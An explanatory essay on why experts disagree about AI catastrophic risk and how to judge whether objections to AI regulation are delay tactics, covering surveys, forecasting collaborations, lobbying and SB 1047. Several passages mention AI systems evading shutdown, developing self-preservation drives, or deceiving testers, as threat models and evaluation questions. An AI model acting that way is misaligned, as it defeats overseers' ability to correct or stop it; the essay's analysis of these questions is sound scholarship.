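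The last column shows the share of conflicts each type would have if conflicts were spread evenly over the premises. For example, if four of the ten premises in a pair of arguments were factual, about 40% of the conflicts would be factual. Guests disagreed about causes and forecasts much more often than an even spread would predict, and about facts and values less often.

The low figure for values doesn't seem to come from an inability to detect them. In a smaller debate about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the conflicts. (They also exceeded their expected share there, but with so few conclusions the excess could be chance.)

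#### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The AI researcher Yann LeCun told Fridman that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them as the technology develops. Roman Yampolskiy, whose list of objections to safety work appeared earlier, compared controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven conflicts between them and marked three as roots:

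- **A forecast:** will superintelligence arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **A causal claim:** if some AI systems go rogue, can good ones stop them?
- **A factual claim:** people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, but does that pattern apply to a disaster that leaves no second chance?

Neither man thought extinction acceptable, so an appeal to the value of human life would not change either one's view. It would be more useful to ask LeCun what would show that progress had stopped being gradual.

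The example also shows how much judgment the classification needs. The models classified the dispute over whether gradual improvement can guarantee safety as a consequence of the dispute over speed, which implies that agreeing about speed would resolve it. But Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety requires extremely complex software that never has a bug, and slow progress wouldn't remove that requirement. It is also doubtful that the third root is factual, because LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on the whole history of countermeasures and still disagree about whether the pattern will continue.

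#### How far to trust the percentages

Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had attributed to 30 guests and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests that the models extract arguments well, but the students did not check which conflicts were roots or what type they were, and the percentages depend on both. The students had also reviewed an earlier version of the output for the same 30 guests, so the score may have improved partly because the revisions suited those cases.

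The host of a single podcast chose all the guests. They gave the reasons they were willing to give in public, and a guest with money in an AI company may have had others. Some pairs consist of a guest interviewed in 2018 and one interviewed in 2026. If the earlier guest thought AI was progressing slowly, the two may conflict because of when they were interviewed, and the earlier guest may since have changed their mind.

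These percentages concern only whether AI threatens humanity, which is their most important limit for anyone studying delay. Arguments about what to do may depend more on values. Koçak and colleagues also compared the views of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether the labour market would adjust without help, which research could clarify. They also disagreed on a question that no forecast will settle, which is whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent policy when it harms some of them.

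### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Field asked AI experts which objections they accepted. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the table, the first column of figures gives the share who agreed, and the others give average ratings.

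| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
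| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The column for safety researchers should be read with caution because it seems to represent only seven people. Every average in it is a multiple of one-seventh before rounding. The other columns may overrepresent people who find the subject interesting, because the response rate was only about 10%.

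At least 20% of the experts must have agreed with two statements that look opposed, since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. A campaigner who treats "the risks are overstated" as opposition to safety work would misjudge these experts. The objection that safety work is a waste of time was the least popular statement.

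Field found that people who expected AI to remain a tool were more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would always work. People who expected AI to develop drives of its own were more likely to want researchers to worry. Field calls these worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

This distinction helps when talking to a skeptic, since someone who thinks of AI as software will find talk of its "goals" confusing. But the correlations don't prove that experts come in two types. They would look much the same if experts were spread along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, with most in the middle.

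#### Does ignorance explain the lack of concern?

Only 21% of the respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The more familiar respondents were with the term, the less they tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew that term, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

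Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but there are at least three other explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern may come before the knowledge. Both the concern and the knowledge may also come from belonging to a community. The safety researchers came mostly from a single fellowship, where people learn the vocabulary and meet others who share the concern. Some skeptics may also have found the basic argument weak and seen no reason to learn its technical terms.

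People who doubt the risks can also cite evidence that the other side doesn't know enough. Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field's results slightly support this view, since the most concerned participants knew a little less about ordinary machine learning.

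Field also ran an experiment in which participants read a randomly assigned text and then rated the nine statements again. The texts were an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but no text had a statistically significant effect.

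Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading one extract is also very different from learning a field. The result doesn't support the idea that skeptics only need to read the right article, but it doesn't rule out that deeper study would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive test. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 skeptics and 11 concerned experts read, debated and looked for the source of their disagreement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

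| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants' median estimate | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap well. Such stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed academics who had worked on joint studies with their opponents, and only about 34% clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had changed.

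The groups' answers to some questions were closer than their headline estimates. Both thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would do severe damage within the next thousand years, such as causing a major fall in population or making people's lives miserable. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this around 2045, and the skeptics around 2450. A skeptic of this kind doesn't think AI is harmless and may sincerely believe there is plenty of time.

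The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But one of the strongest was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. If someone's beliefs are consistent, their current estimate of the risk, *p*, must equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

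*p* = *q* × *p*(yes) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(no)

Here *q* is the probability they give to "yes". A skeptic with a risk estimate of 0.12% might see a 10% chance that the evaluator will find the dangerous abilities. Even if a "no" would reduce their estimate to zero, a "yes" could raise it to at most 0.12% / 0.10 = 1.2%. A finding could therefore alarm this person only if they now consider it very unlikely.

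So when asking a skeptic what would change their mind, it helps to ask how likely they think that is. Someone who names a plausible event and says how much it would change their view has given a serious answer, even if the change would be small. People who are worried should be asked the same question. In the collaboration, the concerned participants said they would be less worried if years passed without AI acquiring those abilities.

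The sample was small, and the organisers recruited people who already disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants. The result shows that careful, well-informed people can argue for weeks in good faith and still disagree by a factor of more than 100. Because of how the participants were chosen, it doesn't show how 22 typical AI researchers would have behaved.

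### Checking a forecast against events

Time can settle some disagreements about forecasts. The first step is to restate the premise as a claim with a measure and a date. For example, "AI is progressing slowly" is too vague to check, but it could be restated as "by the end of 2026, no AI will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours".

The evaluation organisation METR measures something close to this. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 20, 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder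 tasks. The claim above is therefore no longer a good reason to wait.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted in spring that the best 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The November figure of 27 hours can't show on its own how far off this forecast was, because it is based on a much easier standard. Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8. If that horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be near 14 hours by the end of December, so the forecast was probably much too low.

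Forecasters don't always err in this direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. But Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes how a METR researcher made predictions in January 2026 and found within weeks that those about software engineering were much too conservative. It is reasonable to ask someone to update after one missed forecast, and to trust their next forecast less after a series of misses in the same direction.

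The last step is to ask whether the conclusion depends on the forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most real work relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the organisation. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Long horizons are therefore strong evidence against the view that AI can manage only short tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether AI will want to resist shutdown.

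#### Patel and Erdil

People who have seen the same results can still draw different conclusions. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason.

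Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The panel that made the time horizon forecasts was even more cautious. In spring 2026, its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected that agreement by 2050 if it happened.

These dates are for different events, so the gaps between them are hard to interpret. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Someone could accept that estimate, think Patel was probably wrong, and still want governments to prepare for 2029. "Experts disagree about timelines" is therefore a weak argument for waiting unless the speaker explains why a 20% chance is too small to act on.

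The remaining disagreement seems to be partly about why AI has progressed in mathematics. Mathematicians can check a proof, so an AI system can learn from clear successes and failures. Other work gives slower and less certain feedback. If Patel is right that the progress in mathematics will carry over, similar progress should soon appear in research where there are no known answers to check against.

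### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the strongest current case against fearing superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades and with people remaining in control. Their argument doesn't require AI progress to stall.

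Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. Hospitals and courts change even more slowly, with good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

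They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. As in the checkpoints argument, AI systems get power largely from people, who can grant it gradually, monitor what happens and withdraw it. They argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to be catastrophic would fail at many smaller jobs first, so nobody would give it a bigger one. They add that careless companies can suffer commercially. Waymo's self-driving car service had a good safety record and expanded, while Cruise shut down its robotaxi business after a serious accident.

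The best reply to the point about slow adoption is that AI companies can use their own systems to do AI research, so progress could speed up inside a few firms while hospitals and the rest of the economy were still adapting. Patel is concerned about this possibility. The argument about early failures is also much weaker if Bostrom is right that a dangerous system would learn to deceive its testers first.

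Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is real, and they doubt that anyone can give it a meaningful probability. METR's time horizons cannot refute their view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's abilities to advance faster than its adoption. Better evidence would be how quickly organisations let AI make important decisions without human review, and whether systems that fail do so early and visibly.

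Narayanan and Kapoor's view also leads them to oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, since that would concentrate power and leave society relying on a few points of defence. They prefer to build resilience through stronger protection against cyberattacks and other misuse, better monitoring of where AI fails, and protection for whistleblowers. A legislator can fairly cite them against a licensing law, but not against reporting AI failures, which they recommend.

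## Judging whether a speaker is using an objection to delay

A legislator might cite Narayanan and Kapoor against a licensing law because their argument persuaded her, or because a donor wants the law stopped and the argument is convenient. Baum calls the first intellectual skepticism and the second politicized skepticism. The speech could be the same in both cases, so a listener also needs a way to tell which one they are hearing.

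### Intent and motive

Pflieger and De Pryck objected that words alone cannot show whether a statement promotes inaction. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, accept this and suggest what else to look at. They define intent as a judgment of whether someone is purposely spreading misinformation, which for them includes true statements chosen to mislead. Motive is the private reason behind the conduct, which nobody can observe. An outsider can't tell whether a lobbyist opposes a bill out of greed, loyalty or a sincere dislike of government, but can check whether the lobbyist told a committee one thing and investors another.

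Because proof is rare, Lamb and Mattila recommend stating a level of confidence, such as "highly likely" or "unlikely".

To find out how researchers judge intent, Lamb and Mattila went through every article that Google Scholar listed up to March 2024 as citing either the original list of delay arguments or the CARDS study. They kept those that used a stated method to analyse the language of climate policy. Few of these articles discussed intent openly, but many implied it by studying oil companies, trade associations and right-wing think tanks. When researchers did judge intent, they usually considered the speaker's interests, behaviour and track record. Lamb and Mattila added three more clues, mostly from their own experience.

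### The six questions

| Question | Origin | What to look for in a dispute over AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests:** would the policy harm the speaker materially? | Earlier studies | A job, shares or funding from a company the rule would cover |
| **Behaviour:** do the speaker's actions contradict their words or oppose action? | Earlier studies | Votes, donations, amendments and private lobbying |
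| **Track record:** has the speaker made misleading claims repeatedly? | Earlier studies | Repeating a claim after someone has shown it to be false |
| **Density:** does the speaker make many delay arguments at once? | New proposal | A string of objections to a bill, none of them developed |
| **Ambiguity:** does the speaker leave it unclear whether ambitious action is needed? | New proposal | No answer to "What would you support instead?" |
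| **Professional context:** is this an advertisement, speech or media appearance? | New proposal | Testimony by a lobbyist, as opposed to a chat between friends |

Nobody has tested the three new proposals. For example, Lamb and Mattila found no study that had measured density. The other three are older, but the review shows only that researchers rely on them, not that they identify misleading speakers correctly. To test that, someone would need to apply the questions to speakers whose intent was already known, perhaps from court documents, and check whether the answers identified the misleading ones.

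Some of the questions also assume that ambitious action is needed. That is reasonable for climate change, but experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A superforecaster who sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% will oppose some safety laws and see no need for ambitious action, so they would look suspicious on two of the six questions. For AI, it is fairer to ask whether the speaker takes a clear position, whatever it is, and acts consistently with it.

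A speaker's track record needs similar care. Lamb and Mattila are interested in people who used to deny climate change and now argue for delay. Someone who dismissed AGI in 2022 and now calls regulation premature has made a similar shift, but AI has changed so much since then that an honest person should have changed their mind about something. It is stronger evidence of delaying if the speaker's reasons keep changing while the conclusion stays the same.

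Raising many objections at once can also be a misleading sign that a speaker wants to delay. Debaters sometimes pile up weak arguments because nobody has time to answer them all, but a lawyer commenting on a 60-page bill may have ten good objections. A listener can answer one objection and see whether the speaker responds or moves on to the next.

### ExxonMobil and the strongest kind of evidence

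ExxonMobil is the standard climate example. Lamb and Mattila cite historical research showing that the company discussed the causes and risks of climate change internally while playing them down in public. They think such a stark difference suggests the company actively chose what to tell people. ExxonMobil disputes the accusation that it misled the public.

The comparison is strong evidence because the same company was talking about the same subject to two audiences, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what it told the public. It also doesn't require guessing at motives. The only stronger evidence, according to Lamb and Mattila, would be a written statement of intent to mislead, and the tobacco industry's "Doubt is our product" comes close to that.

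For AI, comparable evidence might be a dated test report in which a company's engineers find that a model can evade shutdown, followed by the company's testimony that no model can. Delay arguments are more often about policy, so an internal cost estimate could be just as revealing. Suppose a company's finance department calculates that a testing law would cost 0.1% of revenue, and a month later its lobbyist tells legislators that the law would be ruinous. In both examples, the internal document's writers would need to know the subject, and whoever testified or lobbied would need to have known the document's contents, so one worried engineer's email would not be enough.

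Such documents usually become public through lawsuits. In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) describe a library at the University of California, San Francisco that holds some 150 million pages of industry records. They warn against taking these archives at face value, because some memo writers expected a court to read their memos. AI companies know what happened to the tobacco industry and can be careful about what they write down, so the absence of an incriminating memo is weak evidence of honesty.

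Internal messages about OpenAI's politics have already leaked, including some that Lovely (2026) used in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. A leaked message shows intent to mislead only if it contradicts something the company told the public.

### Applying the questions to AI

Political spending is easy to find, but people can easily misread it. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

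These totals do not show what the companies asked for. In September 2026, Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Election spending has also supported both sides. Fortune (2026) reported in June that groups wanting stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on that year's elections, while groups wanting more freedom for developers had spent $22 million.

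Totals also leave out other forms of influence. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a dozen congressional aides travelled to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules.

#### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). It supports light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

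In 2025 the network and its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign urging Congress to override the states. In 2026 the network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. A rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

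The donors have an obvious interest, and the setting is professional. But Leading the Future says openly that it opposes strict state laws. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that donors to such groups say they are trying to stop the United States from losing the AI race to China. Someone could believe that and spend $25 million on it without misleading anyone.

The evidence of deception concerns the speakers' identities. Transformer reported in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that Build American AI had admitted one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. The newsletter Obsolete, a harsh critic of the network, describes two accounts that investigators linked to the nonprofit. One mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", appeared to belong to such a person and posted violent imagery. Earlier,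 a contractor was found to be using fake AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said it had not known and had ended the contract.

Someone working for the network therefore very likely meant to mislead the public. It is much less clear whether its leaders approved. The fake accounts are also not evidence of whether 50 different state laws would be a burden.

Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, despite having spent millions against its co-author. This could mean that its objection to state laws was a pretext. Transformer's explanation is instead that Leading the Future's backers disagreed with each other. OpenAI had begun to support stronger state laws, while Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm was backing a group that opposed them.

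#### OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, OpenAI answered questions about its connection to the network in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. It said that it had given no money to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that no outside group represented its views. It also said it supported thoughtful regulation and rigorous testing of powerful AI.

A month earlier, the head of Build American AI, Nathan Leamer, had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his project. He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had been consulted when the network was starting but was no longer involved. Obsolete points out that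 Brockman had described his political donations as serving OpenAI's mission, which makes it harder to separate his personal giving from the company's.

Other evidence favours OpenAI. It stopped supporting an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and endorsed a much stronger bill. It also asked California to toughen a law it had once fought, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). In June, Brockman told staff he had no plans to donate again, although Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give $50 million in total. He declined to comment publicly, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

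OpenAI's leaders may be endorsing rules in public while a friendly group fights them. Or the company may be divided, with employees pushing for stronger rules while its president spends his own money on other aims. Stan suggests OpenAI will accept rules as long as it helps write them. All three explanations fit the evidence, so the six questions don't lead to a clear answer. It would help to know what OpenAI's lobbyists asked for in private while legislators were still amending each bill.

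#### Newport

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't seem to be using his doubts about superintelligence to delay action, although calling it a fairy tale would, on its own, class him as a denier. He says that AI companies are causing harm by chasing superintelligence, wants them to follow common-sense safety protocols, and calls for outside intervention because he doubts that they will reform themselves. His position is clear, and his remedy follows from it and would cost the industry money.

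An article from Brookings is a more borderline case. It argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, which has the form of a delay argument. But it also accepts that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence. Because the article names a condition for acting, readers can hold its author to that condition.

### Adding up the clues

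Lamb and Mattila suggest counting how many of the six questions get a "yes", because one "yes" may leave room for doubt while several leave less. Bayes' rule shows when this count is misleading.

Suppose a think-tank fellow testifies that compulsory testing will ruin start-ups. Before checking anything, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the fellow is deliberately misleading the committee. The odds of deliberate deception are therefore 20 to 80, or 0.25.

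The listener then learns that the fellow kept using the argument after the bill's sponsor exempted start-ups. Suppose misleading speakers are three times as likely to do this as sincere ones. The listener multiplies the odds by 3, the clue's likelihood ratio. Next, the listener reads a newspaper report that the fellow ignored an exemption for start-ups, a clue with a likelihood ratio of 2.

If the report is about a different bill, it may be independent evidence, and both ratios count:

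odds = 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5

probability = 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 60%

If it describes the same hearing, the listener has only learned the same fact twice:

odds = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

probability = 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 43%

So counting one fact twice would turn "probably sincere" into "probably misleading". Clues can also partly overlap. If the second clue multiplied the odds by only 1.5 once the first was known, the probability that the speaker is misleading would be about 53%.

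Several of the six questions overlap in this way. A company's lobbyist has a financial interest, speaks in a professional setting and arrives with a long list of arguments. Those are three answers of "yes", but all three come from having the job. Financial interest may also be very weak evidence by itself. If every witness at a hearing works for an AI company, the honest and dishonest ones have the same interest, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change.

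Some clues should lower the estimated probability that a speaker is misleading. Suppose sincere speakers are three times as likely as misleading ones to name a testing rule they would accept. If the fellow names one, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and the probability from 60% to 33%.

These ratios are invented, and nobody has measured real ones for climate or AI. The calculation is still a useful check on an accusation, because the accuser has to estimate how often an honest person would have done the same thing.

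### When judging intent does more harm than good

People with a stake in a conclusion can be right about it. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a focus on extinction may distract from AI's present dangers. One of its four authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, and the other three are university researchers. Google's interests might explain why he finds the argument appealing, but they don't affect whether it is sound. His job title appears beside the essay, so readers can take those interests into account. They can't do so when affiliations are undisclosed, a problem that also comes up in the dispute over how much evidence regulation needs.

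A more serious objection is that accusations of delay can silence critics. Lamb and Mattila warn against using the label to stifle discussion, because people affected by a policy often have real concerns about it. Even when a clue is informative, most of the accusations based on it can be wrong. Suppose 100 people raise an objection and 20 are insincere. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 3 might appear in 12 of those 20 and in 16 of the 80 sincere people. Anyone who accused all 28 would be wrong about 16 of them.

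The mistakes would also favor professionals. A professional lobbyist can learn the six questions and prepare an acceptable answer to "What would you support instead?", while a shop owner worried about the cost of a new rule may never have thought about an alternative. This is a good reason to apply the questions mainly to professionals, and to give more weight to votes and money than to polished answers.

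In *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI has urged candidates to stop calling people "accelerationists" and "doomers". The company might benefit if voters found it harder to tell who opposes regulation, but it is still better to describe people's conduct than to label them. For example, anyone can check the claim "The network spent $8.1 million against the co-author of a safety law", and readers can decide for themselves what it means.

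Judging intent can also waste time. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public debates their character instead of how to regulate their companies. Legislators can usually decide whether to exempt start-ups from a testing rule without knowing whether a witness is sincere. Intent matters more when they have to take someone's word, such as on a cost estimate that only the company can check or a promise to behave well without a law.

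### The charge that extinction warnings serve the industry

Some critics say that the people warning of extinction are themselves delaying action. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have a new tactic of drawing attention away from present harms by warning of much larger future ones. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe.

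His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives backed the call for a pause in AI development, but none of them stopped work. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and implied that only the people building AI could control it.

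Kayser-Bril adds that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. But in a speech in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. She also praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. As a precedent, he says that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a high-speed railway in California.

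Noema's essay adds a financial motive. Investors may forgive a company for not making a profit if it may be building humanity's last invention. The company's safety team can also make ordinary regulation look trivial by comparison. In August 2026, the campaign group Public Citizen made a related complaint, accusing AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

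Parts of this charge are persuasive. AI companies do have an interest in seeming powerful and responsible, and some of their leaders have kept building what they call dangerous. But a person can sincerely fear a race and still take part in it, because stopping alone might only let someone else take the lead. The timing also doesn't show that the warnings caused the EU to weaken its law, since governments had other reasons to want lighter rules, including competition with the United States and China.

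The industry also did not invent the idea. Noema's own history traces it to mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s and to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, published a year before OpenAI was founded. Academics still debate it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, and they describe the claim that AI could escape human control as highly contested. Companies may have amplified the warning for their own purposes, but that is a narrower charge than inventing it.

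Many of the people issuing the warnings seem to mean them. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation makes the statement more credible, though it is weak evidence of what the executives who stayed believe. Newport also treats the companies' staff as true believers, and his view is useful evidence because he thinks the fear is misguided.

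If the warnings were meant to prevent regulation, they have not worked well. Concern about catastrophe has helped to produce the RAISE Act and the Massachusetts proposal, which put obligations on the largest developers. The industry also doesn't have one strategy. Leading the Future, its biggest political network, has spent its money promoting innovation and the race with China, and an X account linked to the network was called "Doomers are dumb".

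Another version of the charge is that large companies want safety rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and that some members of Congress call this a power grab. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. One way to test the accusation is to see whether a company still supports a rule after legislators exempt its smaller rivals.

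The ExxonMobil comparison doesn't transfer directly, because the leaders of AI companies have warned publicly that their products could be catastrophic, whereas oil companies played down the dangers of theirs. For companies that warn of extinction, the useful comparison is between their public warnings and what their lobbyists request in private. Internal messages in which executives dismissed the danger while advertising it to the public would be strong evidence for Kayser-Bril's charge, and would show the reverse of what the ExxonMobil documents showed. He cites no such messages, and he thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they planned it together.

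## A worked case: demands for more evidence before regulating

"We need more evidence before we regulate" is often good advice, but the tobacco industry used the same argument to delay rules for years. It came up again in 2024 in the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The legislators, the governor and researchers on each side explained their positions in writing, so we can classify the objection, identify where they disagreed and compare what they asked for with what they did next.

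### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). The developer also had to test whether the model could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and take reasonable steps to reduce any danger it found. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) adds that the bill required annual audits and the reporting of incidents within 72 hours.

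Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped the plan for a new agency and the threat of perjury charges, and allowed the state attorney general to sue only after harm had occurred or when it was imminent, as Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

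### Lofgren's letters

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported AI regulation in general but said that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on unfinished tests and standards. She saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

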